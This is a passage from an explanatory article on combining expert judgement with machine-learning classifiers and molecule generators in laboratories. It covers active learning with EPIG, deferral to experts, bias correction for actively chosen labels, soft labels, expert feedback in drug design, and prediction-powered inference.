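Labelling the odd candidate would also make two members more credible, but one scores the target 0.9 and the other 0.1, so the target's score would stay at 0.5. Uncertainty sampling would pick the blurred or the odd candidate, and BALD would pick the odd one. EPIG would pick the related candidate, although it is the least uncertain of the three.

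EPIG averages over many targets, so it takes more computing than BALD for a classifier. Unlike some earlier methods, it doesn't require retraining the model for every possible label.

Bickford Smith and colleagues tested EPIG on three standard datasets of telescope readings, satellite images and speech, and it matched or beat BALD on all of them. Its advantage was greatest on a set of handwritten digits in which only the 1s and 7s mattered but the unlabelled images included all ten digits. EPIG still did well when the targets came from the unlabelled images, which is useful for a laboratory that does not know exactly which cases it will meet later. The labels came from existing datasets, so the tests did not show whether a person would find the chosen cases unusually hard to label.

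*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) used the name EPIG before these tests and traces the measure to work by MacKay in 1992. In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024) used EPIG to choose computer-generated molecules for chemists to judge. *When, Where, How* (2026) adapts it to tabular foundation models, which can make predictions from a table of labelled examples without retraining. This version adds the candidate to the table with each possible label in turn and compares the resulting predictions for the target.

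EPIG can miss errors that all members of an ensemble share. If every member scores an image 0.95, learning the image's label cannot change the members' relative credibility, so the image's EPIG is zero. In the audit, a quarter of the microscope images with that score had no defect.

### Handing over cases below a confidence threshold

The simplest way to choose cases for the expert is to set a confidence threshold. The model decides cases where its confidence is above the threshold, and the expert decides the rest. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors among the model's own decisions but gives the expert more work.

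N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, tested this rule on diatoms, microscopic algae that biologists use to assess water quality. The dataset had 35,447 images of 759 taxa (species or similar groups), many with fewer than ten images. The classifier was overconfident, and temperature scaling reduced its expected calibration error from 0.117 to 0.055. The classifier kept 66.2% of the test images at a confidence threshold of 0.934 and passed the rest to a specialist.

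The measure of success was macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses into a score for each taxon, then averages those scores, so rare taxa count as much as common ones. It was 90.35% for all the test images and 99.01% for those the classifier did not refer to the expert. The classifier tended to refer rare taxa, so the higher figure mainly reflects performance on the easier images.

The specialist would still have plenty to do. The classifier correctly named 95% of all the test images, so at least five out of six images it handed over already had the correct name. N'gadi and colleagues simulated the handover, so the 99% doesn't account for specialists' mistakes, which are likely because diatom specialists often disagree about the same specimen.

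Without an expert to take the difficult cases, a system can leave them undecided or guess. *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (2026) measured the effect of guessing on two sets of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Forcing a decision on every deferred case produced more correct answers, but wrong animal labels rose from 3.4% to 6.7% in the first set and from 3.0% to 7.2% in the second. The rate at which the system dismissed real animals as background also rose, from 2.3% to 7.3% in the first set and from 4.1% to 9.2% in the second.

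### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of whether the expert would do any better. Learning to defer adds a second model, or an extra output on the first, that estimates who is more likely to be right. In its simplest form, the rule is to hand over case x if

P(expert is right about x) − P(model is right about x) > c,

where c is the smallest gain in accuracy that justifies the expert's time.

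Suppose the laboratory's expert correctly classifies 95% of sharp images but only 55% of blurred ones. According to the audit, the classifier is correct for 50% of images scored 0.65 and 75% of those scored 0.95. Using a confidence threshold would send the expert a blurred image scored 0.65 before a sharp one scored 0.95. However, the expert's review raises the chance of a correct answer by only 5 percentage points for the blurred image, compared with 20 points for the sharp one.

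CoDoC, a medical system from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, is a well-tested example. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes a small model that is added to an existing diagnostic model and uses only that model's confidence score. The small model learns from past cases for which the score, the clinician's opinion and a definitive test result are all known. It estimates how reliable the clinician and the diagnostic model are at each score, smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores and finds the score ranges in which the clinician is more reliable.

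The main test used breast scans from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In UK screening, two readers normally examine each scan, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

| Arrangement | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Diagnostic model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
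| CoDoC, handing over to two readers | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The combination did at least as well as the two readers and took a third of the work. Dvijotham and colleagues reported a 25% reduction in false alarms, although the figures in the table imply about 20%. The test was retrospective, combining the model's scores with decisions that readers had made years before. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical settings hypothetical.

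The same team found a case in which handover couldn't help much. They tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from Bangladesh. It reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of them but gave no significant improvement for the two most accurate. To check whether a better handover rule existed, the researchers allowed up to ten separate handover ranges and trained the method on the test answers. Even with this unfair advantage, the improvement was close to zero. A laboratory with past expert decisions could run the same check before building a handover system.

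Handover can help most when people and models make different mistakes. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. The combined system reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%.

### Problems with learned handover

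A handover model has to learn from expert answers, which takes up some of the expert time the model is supposed to save. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes reducing this time by asking experts about only selected training cases.

The learned rule may also pick up the wrong pattern. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five based on uncertainty, using about 100,000 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. One learned method mostly handed over images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added noise to the images, it handed over correctly classified images in preference to misclassified ones. Most of the uncertainty-based methods did better, although one consistently got worse as it handed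 over more.

This is a reasonable argument for starting with a simple threshold, but the comparison covered one dataset and scored only the images that the models kept. It therefore didn't test the main attraction of learning to defer, which is that it can use an expert's particular strengths. On images from a camera absent from the training data, none of the classifiers was accurate enough to make comparing handover worthwhile.

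Handover can even make the human less accurate. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that handover methods send people a disproportionate share of rare classes. In one chest X-ray dataset, the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images. Three methods set to hand over 10% of all cases handed over 38% to 48% of that class.

Pesenti and colleagues tested how a lopsided mix affects people by asking 226 online participants to sort 150 galaxy images that had been handed over for human review into smooth and non-smooth. Participants correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when they saw equal numbers of each type, 62% when nine out of ten images were smooth, and 79% when only one in ten was. The researchers suspect that people expect a more even mix and begin to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row.

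The participants weren't astronomers and received no feedback, so the effect on experts may be smaller. Even so, CoDoC's retrospective test could not detect such an effect, because the readers had made their decisions during ordinary screening. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the mix may be uneven, which is easy to do, but they did not test it.

### Errors made with confidence

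If the audit's rates hold for all 10,000 microscope images, the classifier makes 1,500 errors.

| Score | Images | Errors | Errors per 100 images reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 500 false alarms | 25 |
| 0.65 | 1,000 | 500 false alarms | 50 |
| 0.10 | 7,000 | 500 missed defects | 7 |

Suppose the expert reviews all 1,000 images scored 0.65 and makes no mistakes. This removes 500 errors and is the most efficient use of the first 1,000 reviews. But the other 1,000 errors remain, because the classifier was confident about those images and a rule based on uncertainty never sends them to the expert.

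After the review, the laboratory would count 2,500 defective images. This total would be correct only because the 500 remaining false alarms cancel out the 500 missed defects, so the laboratory could not detect the errors from the total.

The classifier's scores are also a bad guide to what the expert should review next. They imply an error rate of 5% among images scored 0.95 and 10% among those scored 0.10, so an expert relying on them would review the low-scoring images. But the audit found that the error rate is more than three times as high among the high-scoring images as among the low-scoring ones.

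Only cases chosen regardless of the score can reveal this, so the expert needs to spend some time on a random audit. The 500 images in the audit contained 75 errors, a rate of 15%, with a 95% range of about 12% to 18%. An audit of this size measures common errors well but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault affects one image in 1,000, 500 random images have a 61% chance of including no affected images. A search for anomalies is better suited to finding such faults.

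### Bias from actively chosen labels

The images an expert labels through queries and handovers don't represent the whole collection. If the expert labels 230 of the 1,000 uncertain images and 270 of the other 9,000, instead of a random sample, the expected result is 115 errors in the first group and 30 in the second. That is 145 errors in 500 images, or 29%, almost twice the true rate.

Weighting corrects this by counting each label for the number of images it represents:

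| Group | Images | Labelled | Images per label | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 1,000 | 230 | 4.35 | 115 | 500 |
| All others | 9,000 | 270 | 33.3 | 30 | 1,000 |

The estimated total is 1,500 errors, or 15%. The calculation works only if the expert's images are chosen at random within each group. Methods for calculating a confidence interval for an estimate from selectively labelled data use similar weights.

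Active learning is more complicated because each new label may change which case comes next. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this situation. If the collection has N cases and the expert labels M of them, the weight for the error on the m-th case is

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1 ],

where q_m is the probability with which the algorithm chose that case from those still unlabelled. Under random sampling, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. A case that was twice as likely to be chosen gets a weight of roughly one half, provided that M is much smaller than N. The average of the weighted errors is an unbiased estimate of the model's average error.

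Weighting works only if every unlabelled case has some chance of selection, so it fails under a rule that always picks the highest-ranked case. If the laboratory never labels an image scored 0.10, no weighting can account for the 500 missed defects. Farquhar and colleagues suggest an easy fix: pick a case at random with a small fixed probability and follow the usual rule the rest of the time. That probability shouldn't be too small, because a case that had little chance of selection gets a very large weight, which makes the estimate unstable.

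The same bias affects training, which adjusts a model to reduce its average error on the labelled cases. If most of those cases are unusual, the model may fit them at the expense of ordinary ones. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by fitting a straight line to curved data. Using actively chosen points moved the line away from the best fit for the whole collection, and weighting the points moved it almost all the way back.

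With neural networks, weighted training gave similar or slightly worse results. Farquhar and colleagues explain this through overfitting, in which a flexible model matches its training labels so closely that its error on them is misleadingly low. Active selection has the opposite effect because the chosen cases are harder than average. The two distortions partly cancel out, and weighting removes only the second.

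Weighting is therefore most useful when training simple models that have little room to overfit. It is also nearly always sensible when measuring a finished model's error, provided the model did not train on the labels used for the measurement. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 widely cited papers on active learning with images and neural networks. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

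### Dividing a fixed budget of expert hours

Suppose the laboratory can pay for 25 hours of expert time, enough to examine 1,500 images at one minute each. It could use the classifier's scores to choose all 1,500, or it could have the expert audit 500 random images first and use the results to choose the other 1,000.

| Stage | Following the scores | Auditing first |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | none | 500 images, 75 errors |
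| Uncertain images | 1,000 images, 500 errors | 950 images, 475 errors |
| Remaining time | 500 low-scoring images, 36 errors | 50 high-scoring images, 12 errors |
| Errors corrected | 536 | 562 |

The audit is worthwhile here because it shows that the high-scoring images contain more errors than their scores suggest. If the scores had been accurate, the expert would have made only about five fewer corrections with the audit than without it, since the images it replaced contained few errors. The audit also gives the laboratory an estimate of the errors that remain.

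The trade-off is harder with a smaller budget. If the expert could label only 1,000 images, choosing only uncertain ones would correct 500 errors, while using 500 of the labels for an audit would reduce that to 325. A smaller audit is then reasonable, but with no audit the laboratory would have no idea how many of the confident decisions are wrong.

The value of queries depends on how many cases the model still has to classify. Suppose 300 queries would reduce the classifier's error rate from 15% to 13%. If the expert instead reviewed 300 uncertain images, they would correct about 150 errors immediately. The improved classifier would need to process 7,500 images to avoid as many. Queries are therefore worthwhile for a survey that will run for years, but not for a small final batch.

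A sensible order is to run the audit, choose queries, retrain the model and then decide which cases to hand over, because retraining changes the scores. If the laboratory has kept the audit labels out of training, it can measure the new model's errors on the same images without more expert time. When new images arrive, the expert should spend some time on a fresh random sample in case the data have changed. Mixing this sample in with the handovers would also make the expert's queue less lopsided.

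In all these figures, a false alarm and a missed defect count as equally bad. The expert finds one false alarm in every two images scored 0.65, but only one missed defect in every 14 images scored 0.10. If a missed defect is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm, the expert should examine the low-scoring images first, even though the classifier is usually right about them.

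## Retraining the model on expert answers and corrections

Once the laboratory has chosen which images to show the expert, it has to decide what to ask about each one and how to use the answers to change the classifier. Laboratories usually ask for a yes-or-no label, but this doesn't record that the expert is only 70% sure, or can see that the classifier is relying on the wrong part of the image.

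| What the expert gives | Example | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| A label | "Defect" | A new training case with the label 1 |
| A probability | "70% likely to be a defect" | A training case with the label 0.7, known as a soft label |
| A label with a confidence | "No defect, 60% sure" | A training case with the label 0, whose error counts 0.6 times as much |
| A comparison | "A defect is more likely in image A than in image B" | A penalty if the model scores B above A |
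| A correction of reasons | "Ignore the scale bar" | A penalty for relying on the scale bar, or a direct change to the model |

Comparisons suit questions with no natural scale, such as which of two molecules a chemist would rather make. *PegaPlus* (Fährrolfes, Sieg and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier interface that asked chemists this question. A common method gives each case a score s and assumes that the expert picks A over B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)). Training then finds the scores that make the expert's choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing. The laboratory would still need some ordinary labels to turn each case's score into a probability.

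### Soft labels

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. For an image with label q and predicted probability p, this is

loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

If the expert's probability for a label, q, is 1, the loss keeps falling as the classifier's probability, p, approaches 1. If q is 0.7, the loss is lowest when p is also 0.7, so training penalizes predictions that are more confident than the expert's.

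Suppose the classifier gives a blurred image a score of 0.95 and the expert is 70% sure that it shows a defect. If the expert has to choose one label and picks "defect", the loss is only 0.05 and training barely changes the score. With a soft label of 0.7, the loss is 0.93, above its minimum of 0.61, and training lowers the score toward 0.7.

A laboratory with several experts could average their yes-or-no labels instead, but this loses any doubt the experts share. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) point out in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* that if every annotator is 51% sure of the same answer and has to pick, the labels will look unanimous.

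In one study, 248 online workers sorted 1,000 small photographs into ten categories. Earlier annotators had disagreed about most of the photographs. For each one, a worker gave the most likely category and its probability, could add a second category and its probability, and ticked any categories that were definitely wrong. If a worker said 70% truck and 20% car, the remaining 10% was divided equally among the other categories the worker hadn't ruled out. Each would get 1.25% if all eight were still possible, or 5% if the worker had ruled out six.

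Collins and colleagues then trained classifiers on 7,000 photographs, changing the labels of 900 of them. They compared their soft labels, about six per photograph, with an existing set of about 51 ordinary labels per photograph. Lower figures are better in both columns.

| Labels for the 900 photographs | Cross-entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary label | 2.03 | 0.277 |
| Uniform labels, the same for every photograph | 1.60 | 0.203 |
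| About 51 ordinary labels, averaged | 1.33 | 0.201 |
| About six soft labels, averaged | 1.37 | 0.203 |

In the second row, uniform labels, which contain no information about the photograph, improved calibration as much as the workers' judgements did. Most of that improvement therefore seems to come from making the classifier less confident in general. The workers' knowledge is reflected in the cross-entropy, which also rewards putting the probability on the right categories.

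The workers took a median of 32 seconds per photograph to give a soft label, compared with about 1.8 seconds for an ordinary label, so six soft labels took 192 seconds and 51 ordinary ones about 92. Soft labels are not worth the extra time if annotators are plentiful, but a laboratory may have only one expert. When each photograph had a single annotator, soft labels reduced the calibration error from 0.45 to 0.38 in one test, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

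Asking only for the two most likely categories, without percentages, may work nearly as well. Giving equal probability to each worker's two most likely categories, and ignoring the stated percentages, produced a cross-entropy of 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full soft labels, and about the same calibration. The microscope images have only two categories, so the equivalent would be to let the expert answer "unsure" and record 0.5.

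### When uncertain feedback makes predictions worse

Soft labels let a model learn from an expert's uncertainty, but a model trained only on answers given with certainty may handle uncertain ones badly. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, using models that predict in two stages. Such a model might first estimate whether a chest X-ray shows findings such as a lung lesion or a fracture, then predict a disease from those estimates. A radiologist who disagrees with an estimate can replace it, and the model then recalculates its prediction.

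The researchers first simulated uncertain corrections to models for handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Models trained only on labels without uncertainty benefited much less from corrections as the corrections became less certain. Including some uncertain labels in training restored part of the benefit, but including too much uncertainty did harm.

They then used photographs of 200 bird species. The original annotators had marked their descriptions of each bird as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The researchers had to choose a number to stand for "probably", and their choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy greatly. It is safer to ask annotators for the number, or at least to agree beforehand on what each word means.

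To get better data, the researchers asked 89 online participants to describe two photographs each. The participants covered 28 features, such as wing colour and beak shape, and spread their probability over the possible options. They tended to understate small probabilities and overstate large ones. Feeding their answers to the models corrected some wrong predictions but made some right ones wrong. Models trained on the older uncertain labels did better with these answers, but the problem remained. *How sure is sure?*, a University of Cambridge news article about the study, reports that people also lowered the overall performance of the combined systems.

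This was a hard test for human feedback. The participants weren't bird experts, about half the photographs were ones the models had already misclassified, and some of the features weren't visible. An ornithologist would probably have done better. Even so, a laboratory shouldn't assume that human answers are always more accurate than the model's estimates. It can compare the two on cases with known answers before letting corrections override the model.

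### A generator that exploits its predictor's errors

In drug design, one model often proposes molecules and another predicts their properties. Nahal and colleagues used REINVENT, a neural network that generates molecules as strings of characters. It initially produces molecules like those in a large chemical database, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for molecules that the property predictor scores highly.

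The predictor was trained on few molecules, so it will overrate some unfamiliar ones. The generator receives the same reward for these as for good molecules, so it learns to produce more of them. After enough training, many of the top-scoring molecules may score highly because of the predictor's mistakes.

The main test was on DRD2, a dopamine receptor. The predictor was a random forest trained on 240 molecules, of which 62 were active against the receptor. The molecules had only two basic skeletons between them, to imitate the narrow data available early in a drug project. A second predictor, trained on 250 molecules, estimated penalised LogP. This score measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water, with deductions for features such as being hard to synthesise. The target range was 2 to 4.

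The study used an "oracle" instead of laboratory tests to supply the answers that counted as true. The oracle was another model for DRD2 and a calculation for LogP.

The feedback loop had four steps:

1. The generator trains for 250 steps with the current predictor as its guide, and the program saves the high-scoring molecules.
2. An algorithm picks a small batch of them for the expert. One option was EPIG, which favours molecules whose labels should reduce uncertainty about other promising candidates.
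3. The expert confirms or refutes the prediction that each molecule has the desired property.
4. The predictor retrains on the original data and the expert's answers. After five batches, the generator resumes with the new predictor.

The predictor's error fell after each update but rose again as the generator moved on to unfamiliar molecules. For LogP, feedback every 250 steps worked best. At intervals of 150 steps, the generator seemed to have too little time to adapt, and at 500 or 1,000 steps, the predictor could fall behind the generator. For DRD2, the interval made little difference.

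### Weighting an answer by the expert's confidence

Retraining looks for the predictor that minimises

(1/N) Σ loss(original molecule) + (1/T) Σ u × loss(queried molecule),

where N is the number of original molecules, T is the number of expert answers and u is the expert's confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1. Because the formula averages the two groups separately, a few opinions can count for a great deal. With 240 original molecules and a batch of ten answers, one fully confident answer has the weight of 24 original molecules.

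The chemists in the study answered on a slider from 0% (strongly disagree that the molecule is active) to 100% (strongly agree). Suppose a chemist sets it to 40%. This is below 50%, so the molecule gets the label 0, for inactive. The confidence is 100% − 40% = 60%, so the label gets a weight of 0.6.

A soft label would treat the same answer differently:

| Treatment of 40% agreement | Loss | Prediction with the lowest loss |
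|---|---|---|
| Label 0 with weight 0.6 | −0.6 ln(1 − p) | 0 |
| Soft label of 0.4 | −0.4 ln p − 0.6 ln(1 − p) | 0.4 |

If a well-calibrated chemist gives each of ten similar molecules a 40% chance of being active, about four of them are active. Soft labels would correctly move the predictor towards 0.4 for such molecules, while weighted labels would move it towards 0. The weight makes this effect smaller, which matters when other data disagree, but the predictor still moves towards a certainty that the chemist never expressed.

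The slider starts at 50%, and chemists with no opinion could leave it there. The same rule would still give their answer a weight of 0.5, half that of a completely confident one. It would be better to ignore these answers or use a weight that falls to zero at 50%. For example, if the weight were twice the distance from 50%, the 40% answer would have a weight of 0.2.

### Simulated chemists

Before involving real chemists, Nahal and colleagues simulated them by adding random noise to the oracle's answers. For LogP, the noise had a standard deviation of 0, 1 or 5, and 5 is two and a half times the width of the target range. For DRD2, where the answers are probabilities, the standard deviation was 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. At 0.3, a simulated chemist would rate a molecule with a true probability of 0.8 below 0.5 about one time in six, and at 0.7, about one time in three.

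Feedback helped even when it was very noisy. The table shows the average gap between the predictor and the oracle for the final high-scoring molecules, with ten molecules per batch.

| How the algorithm chose molecules | LogP error (noise 5) | DRD2 error (noise 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 2.15 | 0.61 |
| Random | 1.91 | 0.15 |
| Highest predicted score | 1.42 | 0.31 |
| Highest uncertainty | 1.29 | 0.14 |
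| EPIG | 1.35 | 0.23 |

For DRD2, getting any feedback mattered more than how the algorithm chose the molecules, and choosing them at random worked very well. The researchers still used EPIG with the real chemists, partly because it had led to more drug-like molecules that were easier to synthesise.

These simulations probably overstate how well the method works. The noise averages out to about zero over many answers, so the predictor can recover the truth from a chemist who is often wrong, but it would learn an expert's bias, which does not average out.

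The researchers also compared feedback with Platt scaling, the two-number recalibration method, applied to the DRD2 predictor before generation began. Feedback reduced the error more, as one would expect, since Platt scaling normally keeps molecules in the same order and so leaves an overrated molecule near the top of the list. It also uses no information about the new molecules the generator later produces, which are the ones the expert sees.

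Another option was to reward the generator for staying close to the training molecules. This gave the lowest error for LogP, but it defeats much of the purpose of a program meant to find new kinds of molecule.

### Three real chemists

Three chemists, all co-authors of the study, then replaced the simulated experts. Two specialised in generative chemistry and the third had more experience in medicinal chemistry. Each judged 50 molecules per round for three rounds. For each molecule, the interface showed similar molecules known to be active and highlighted the parts of the judged molecule that had raised or lowered its predicted activity.

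The generator now had to find molecules that were active against DRD2, resembled drugs and were unlikely to affect hERG, a heart channel linked to dangerous side effects. The chemists' answers changed only the DRD2 predictor. These are the averages for the 500 top-scoring molecules:

| | No feedback | Chemist 1 | Chemist 2 | Chemist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted DRD2 activity | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
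| DRD2 activity according to the oracle | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Average error | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Drug-likeness (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Difficulty of synthesis (lower is better) | 3.04 | 2.75 | 2.82 | 3.08 |

Only Chemist 3's feedback made the molecules much more active. A badly worded question may explain much of the difference. The interface asked the first two chemists, "How much would you prioritize this molecule as a DRD2 binder?" Chemist 1, who had never worked on DRD2, thought this meant how promising the molecule was as a starting point for a drug, and favoured stable molecules that would be easy to make. Chemist 2, who was also unfamiliar with the DRD2 data, misunderstood the aim too. The predictor did learn from these two chemists' feedback, since the molecules became easier to synthesise.

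The researchers changed the question for Chemist 3 to "How strongly do you agree with this molecule being predicted as a DRD2 binder?" Chemist 3 understood the task and judged the molecules by comparing them with known DRD2 actives. But because the wording and the chemist changed together, it is unclear how much each contributed. The reported p-values, some smaller than 10^−200, do not resolve this because they come from comparing hundreds of molecules from single runs, which gives little indication of how another chemist would do.

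### Better accuracy or better calibration?

The study shows that predictions for the top-scoring molecules became more accurate, meaning closer to the oracle's. It provides weaker evidence of better calibration, which the researchers did not measure directly.

On average, the predictor was less overconfident with feedback. Without feedback, its predicted activity was 0.43 higher than the oracle's. The gap fell to 0.25 for Chemist 1, 0.32 for Chemist 2 and 0.10 for Chemist 3. Each gap matches the average error to within rounding, which suggests that the predictor still overrated nearly all of these molecules, though by a smaller margin.

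In Chemist 2's results, the error fell by about a quarter, but only because the predicted scores came down. According to the oracle, the molecules were no more active than before. This is progress for a project that needs accurate probabilities but almost no gain for one that needs active molecules, so it helps to look at more than the error.

### Learning what a chemist wants

Chemist 1's answers would have been useful in a system designed to learn preferences. Sundin, Voronov and colleagues had already built one for REINVENT in *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (2022). A chemist lists the properties that matter and guesses a good range for each. The system then shows the chemist molecules to mark as good or not good, and uses the answers to refine the ranges.

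The system treats the ends of each range as uncertain, with a standard deviation of one eighth of the range's width. If a chemist asks for a molecular weight between 300 and 500, each end starts with a standard deviation of 25. Sundin and colleagues assume that the chemist will approve a molecule with a probability equal to its current score, and the system uses Bayes' theorem to update the ends after each answer. If the chemist keeps rejecting molecules that weigh about 480 and are otherwise fine, the upper end moves down. The researchers acknowledge that choosing molecules actively may bias the estimates, but they do not correct for this.

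A chemist can speak with much more authority about the goal of a project than about whether a molecule binds to a receptor. Bayesian updating on the chemist's answers can still go wrong if the chemist is inconsistent or changes their mind, because the model assumes a fixed goal.

PegaPlus learns from corrections that a chemist chooses to make. It sorts molecules into groups on a screen, and the chemist drags any misplaced molecule to the right group. After each move, the program makes the smallest change to its classification rule that puts the molecule where the chemist wants it, then regroups the others. A new correction may undo an earlier one. Fährrolfes and colleagues report that the program halved the number of corrections needed, but they simulated the chemist using eight existing datasets of 27 to 158 molecules.

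An expert can also steer the search without retraining the model. *GEMS* (Robinson, Weissbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool with which chemists change the scoring function, delete molecules or redraw them while an evolutionary algorithm runs. In one comparison, software found a way to synthesise 65 of the top 100 molecules from an expert-guided run, compared with 32 from an unguided run. The unguided molecules had higher scores, but this may reflect the scoring function more than the quality of the molecules. Three environmental scientists slightly preferred the guided set in a blind comparison but were very unsure of their judgement.

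### Correcting the model's reasons

More labels do not always fix a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose most of the laboratory's training images labelled defective came from one microscope, which prints a scale bar in the corner. The classifier may learn to use the scale bar as evidence of a defect. More labels from the same collection will mostly fit this rule, but an expert who sees which pixels influence the score can spot the problem at once.

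The expert marks the corner as irrelevant, and a common way of using this correction is to add a penalty to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ (m_i × g_i)².

Here m_i is 1 for each pixel the expert marked and 0 for the rest, g_i is how much the prediction changes when pixel i changes slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when small changes to the marked pixels have no effect on the prediction. A simpler method adds copies of the images with random content in the corner and the labels unchanged, so that the corner no longer helps the model predict the label.

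Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, used corrections of this kind in plant phenotyping, the measurement of plants' observable traits. Experts stopped a neural network from relying on features unrelated to the disease it was meant to detect. The team included a plant-disease researcher who could recognise real symptoms, and who helped to design the dataset and took part in the biological analysis.

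After a correction like this, accuracy on the original type of image may fall, because the shortcut worked there. The laboratory should therefore compare the old and new classifiers on images without the misleading clue, such as defective samples photographed with another microscope. The method also depends on the expert noticing the problem. If the classifier relies on a faint difference in lighting across the whole image, the expert may see nothing obvious to mark.

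### Editing a readable model

Some models are simple enough for an expert to change directly. A generalised additive model adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

log-odds of a defect = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + …

The expert can plot each f as a curve and inspect it. Suppose x_1 is the length of a dark line in a microscope image. The curve rises with length, as it should, but drops for the longest lines because the training set had only three of them, all wrongly labelled as sound. The expert can redraw that part of the curve. If the new curve raises the contribution from −1.0 to 1.5, the odds of a defect increase about twelvefold, so an image that scored 0.30 now scores 0.84.

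One edit to the curve affects every image with a long line, so it can help or harm the model far more than a single label can. The laboratory should keep the original curve and compare both versions on labelled images before using the new one.

Kim, Mahesh and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated discovery of CO2-to-C3-hydrocarbon electrocatalysts with human-in-the-loop*, edited a model in this way while looking for catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into hydrocarbons with three carbon atoms, such as propylene. Robots made the metal alloys and the equipment tested 30 catalysts in two hours, according to *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The scientists used a program called GAM Changer to edit the classifier's curves according to what they knew about the short-lived molecules that form on a catalyst's surface.

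Huerta and colleagues give the editing too much credit when they say that this editable model cut the search for a record-breaking propylene catalyst from an estimated 60 weeks to five. The 60-week figure is for conventional experiments, which would also have lacked the robots and the parallel testing. Working out what the editing contributed would require running the same search with the unedited model. Edward Sargent, a senior researcher on the catalyst project, co-wrote the later account, so it is not an independent assessment.

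### An opinion in place of a measurement

The main objection to retraining on expert answers is that they are opinions rather than measurements. A chemist looking at a drawing of a molecule does not observe whether it binds to a receptor. If the chemist is wrong, the retrained predictor may be wrong too, and may look more trustworthy because an expert has approved it.

Nahal and colleagues reply that the measurement is usually not available in time to guide the generator. Making and testing a new molecule takes time and money, so laboratories tend to test molecules in batches. Between batches, the generator would continue to exploit the predictor's uncorrected errors. Even a fallible chemist may steer the generator away from obvious mistakes and leave better candidates for the next batch.

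This is a good reason to use expert answers provisionally, as long as the expert knows more than the predictor about the molecules being judged. That is plausible when the predictor was trained on only 240 molecules, but much less so when it was trained on tens of thousands of measurements. The study cannot settle this, because its simulated chemists were right on average by design and its real chemists were compared with another model. A convincing test would be to synthesise the top molecules from runs with and without feedback.

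A laboratory should store expert answers separately from measurements and replace each answer when its test result arrives. The results can also show how reliable the remaining answers are. Suppose a chemist gave 20 molecules an 80% chance of being active, and tests find that ten are. The laboratory should then treat the chemist's other 80% answers as closer to 50%, although 20 tests give only a rough estimate. It should also test a few molecules that the chemist rejected, because otherwise it can't learn how many active ones it has discarded.

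## Correcting a scientific estimate with expert labels

A laboratory that only wants to know what share of its images show a defect can leave its classifier unchanged and use an expert's labels to correct the estimate.

### Why predictions are not measurements

The simplest estimate is the share of images that the classifier flags, which is 3,000 out of 10,000, or 30%. If the laboratory treats the flags as measurements, the standard formula for a proportion gives a 95% confidence interval of

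0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 10,000),

or 29.1% to 30.9%. A sound 95% interval contains the true share in 95% of repeated samples. But the expert found defects in only 25% of the audit sample, well outside this one. The estimate is biased because the classifier's false alarms outnumber its missed defects. The interval is too narrow because the formula allows for chance in which images the laboratory collected, but not for errors in the flags. Collecting more images makes this worse. With a million of them, the interval would run from 29.9% to 30.1%, still around the wrong value.

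The laboratory could use only the 500 expert labels. The expert found 125 defects, so the estimate is 25%, with an interval of 21.2% to 28.8%. This method is statistically sound, but it doesn't use the classifier's predictions for the other 9,500 images.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. Their method rests on a simple identity:

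average true label = average prediction + average of (true label − prediction).

Predictions are cheap, so the laboratory can calculate the first average from thousands of images. It needs the expert only for the second, which a small random sample can estimate. With N unlabelled cases, n labelled cases, a prediction f for each case and an expert label y for each labelled one, the formula is

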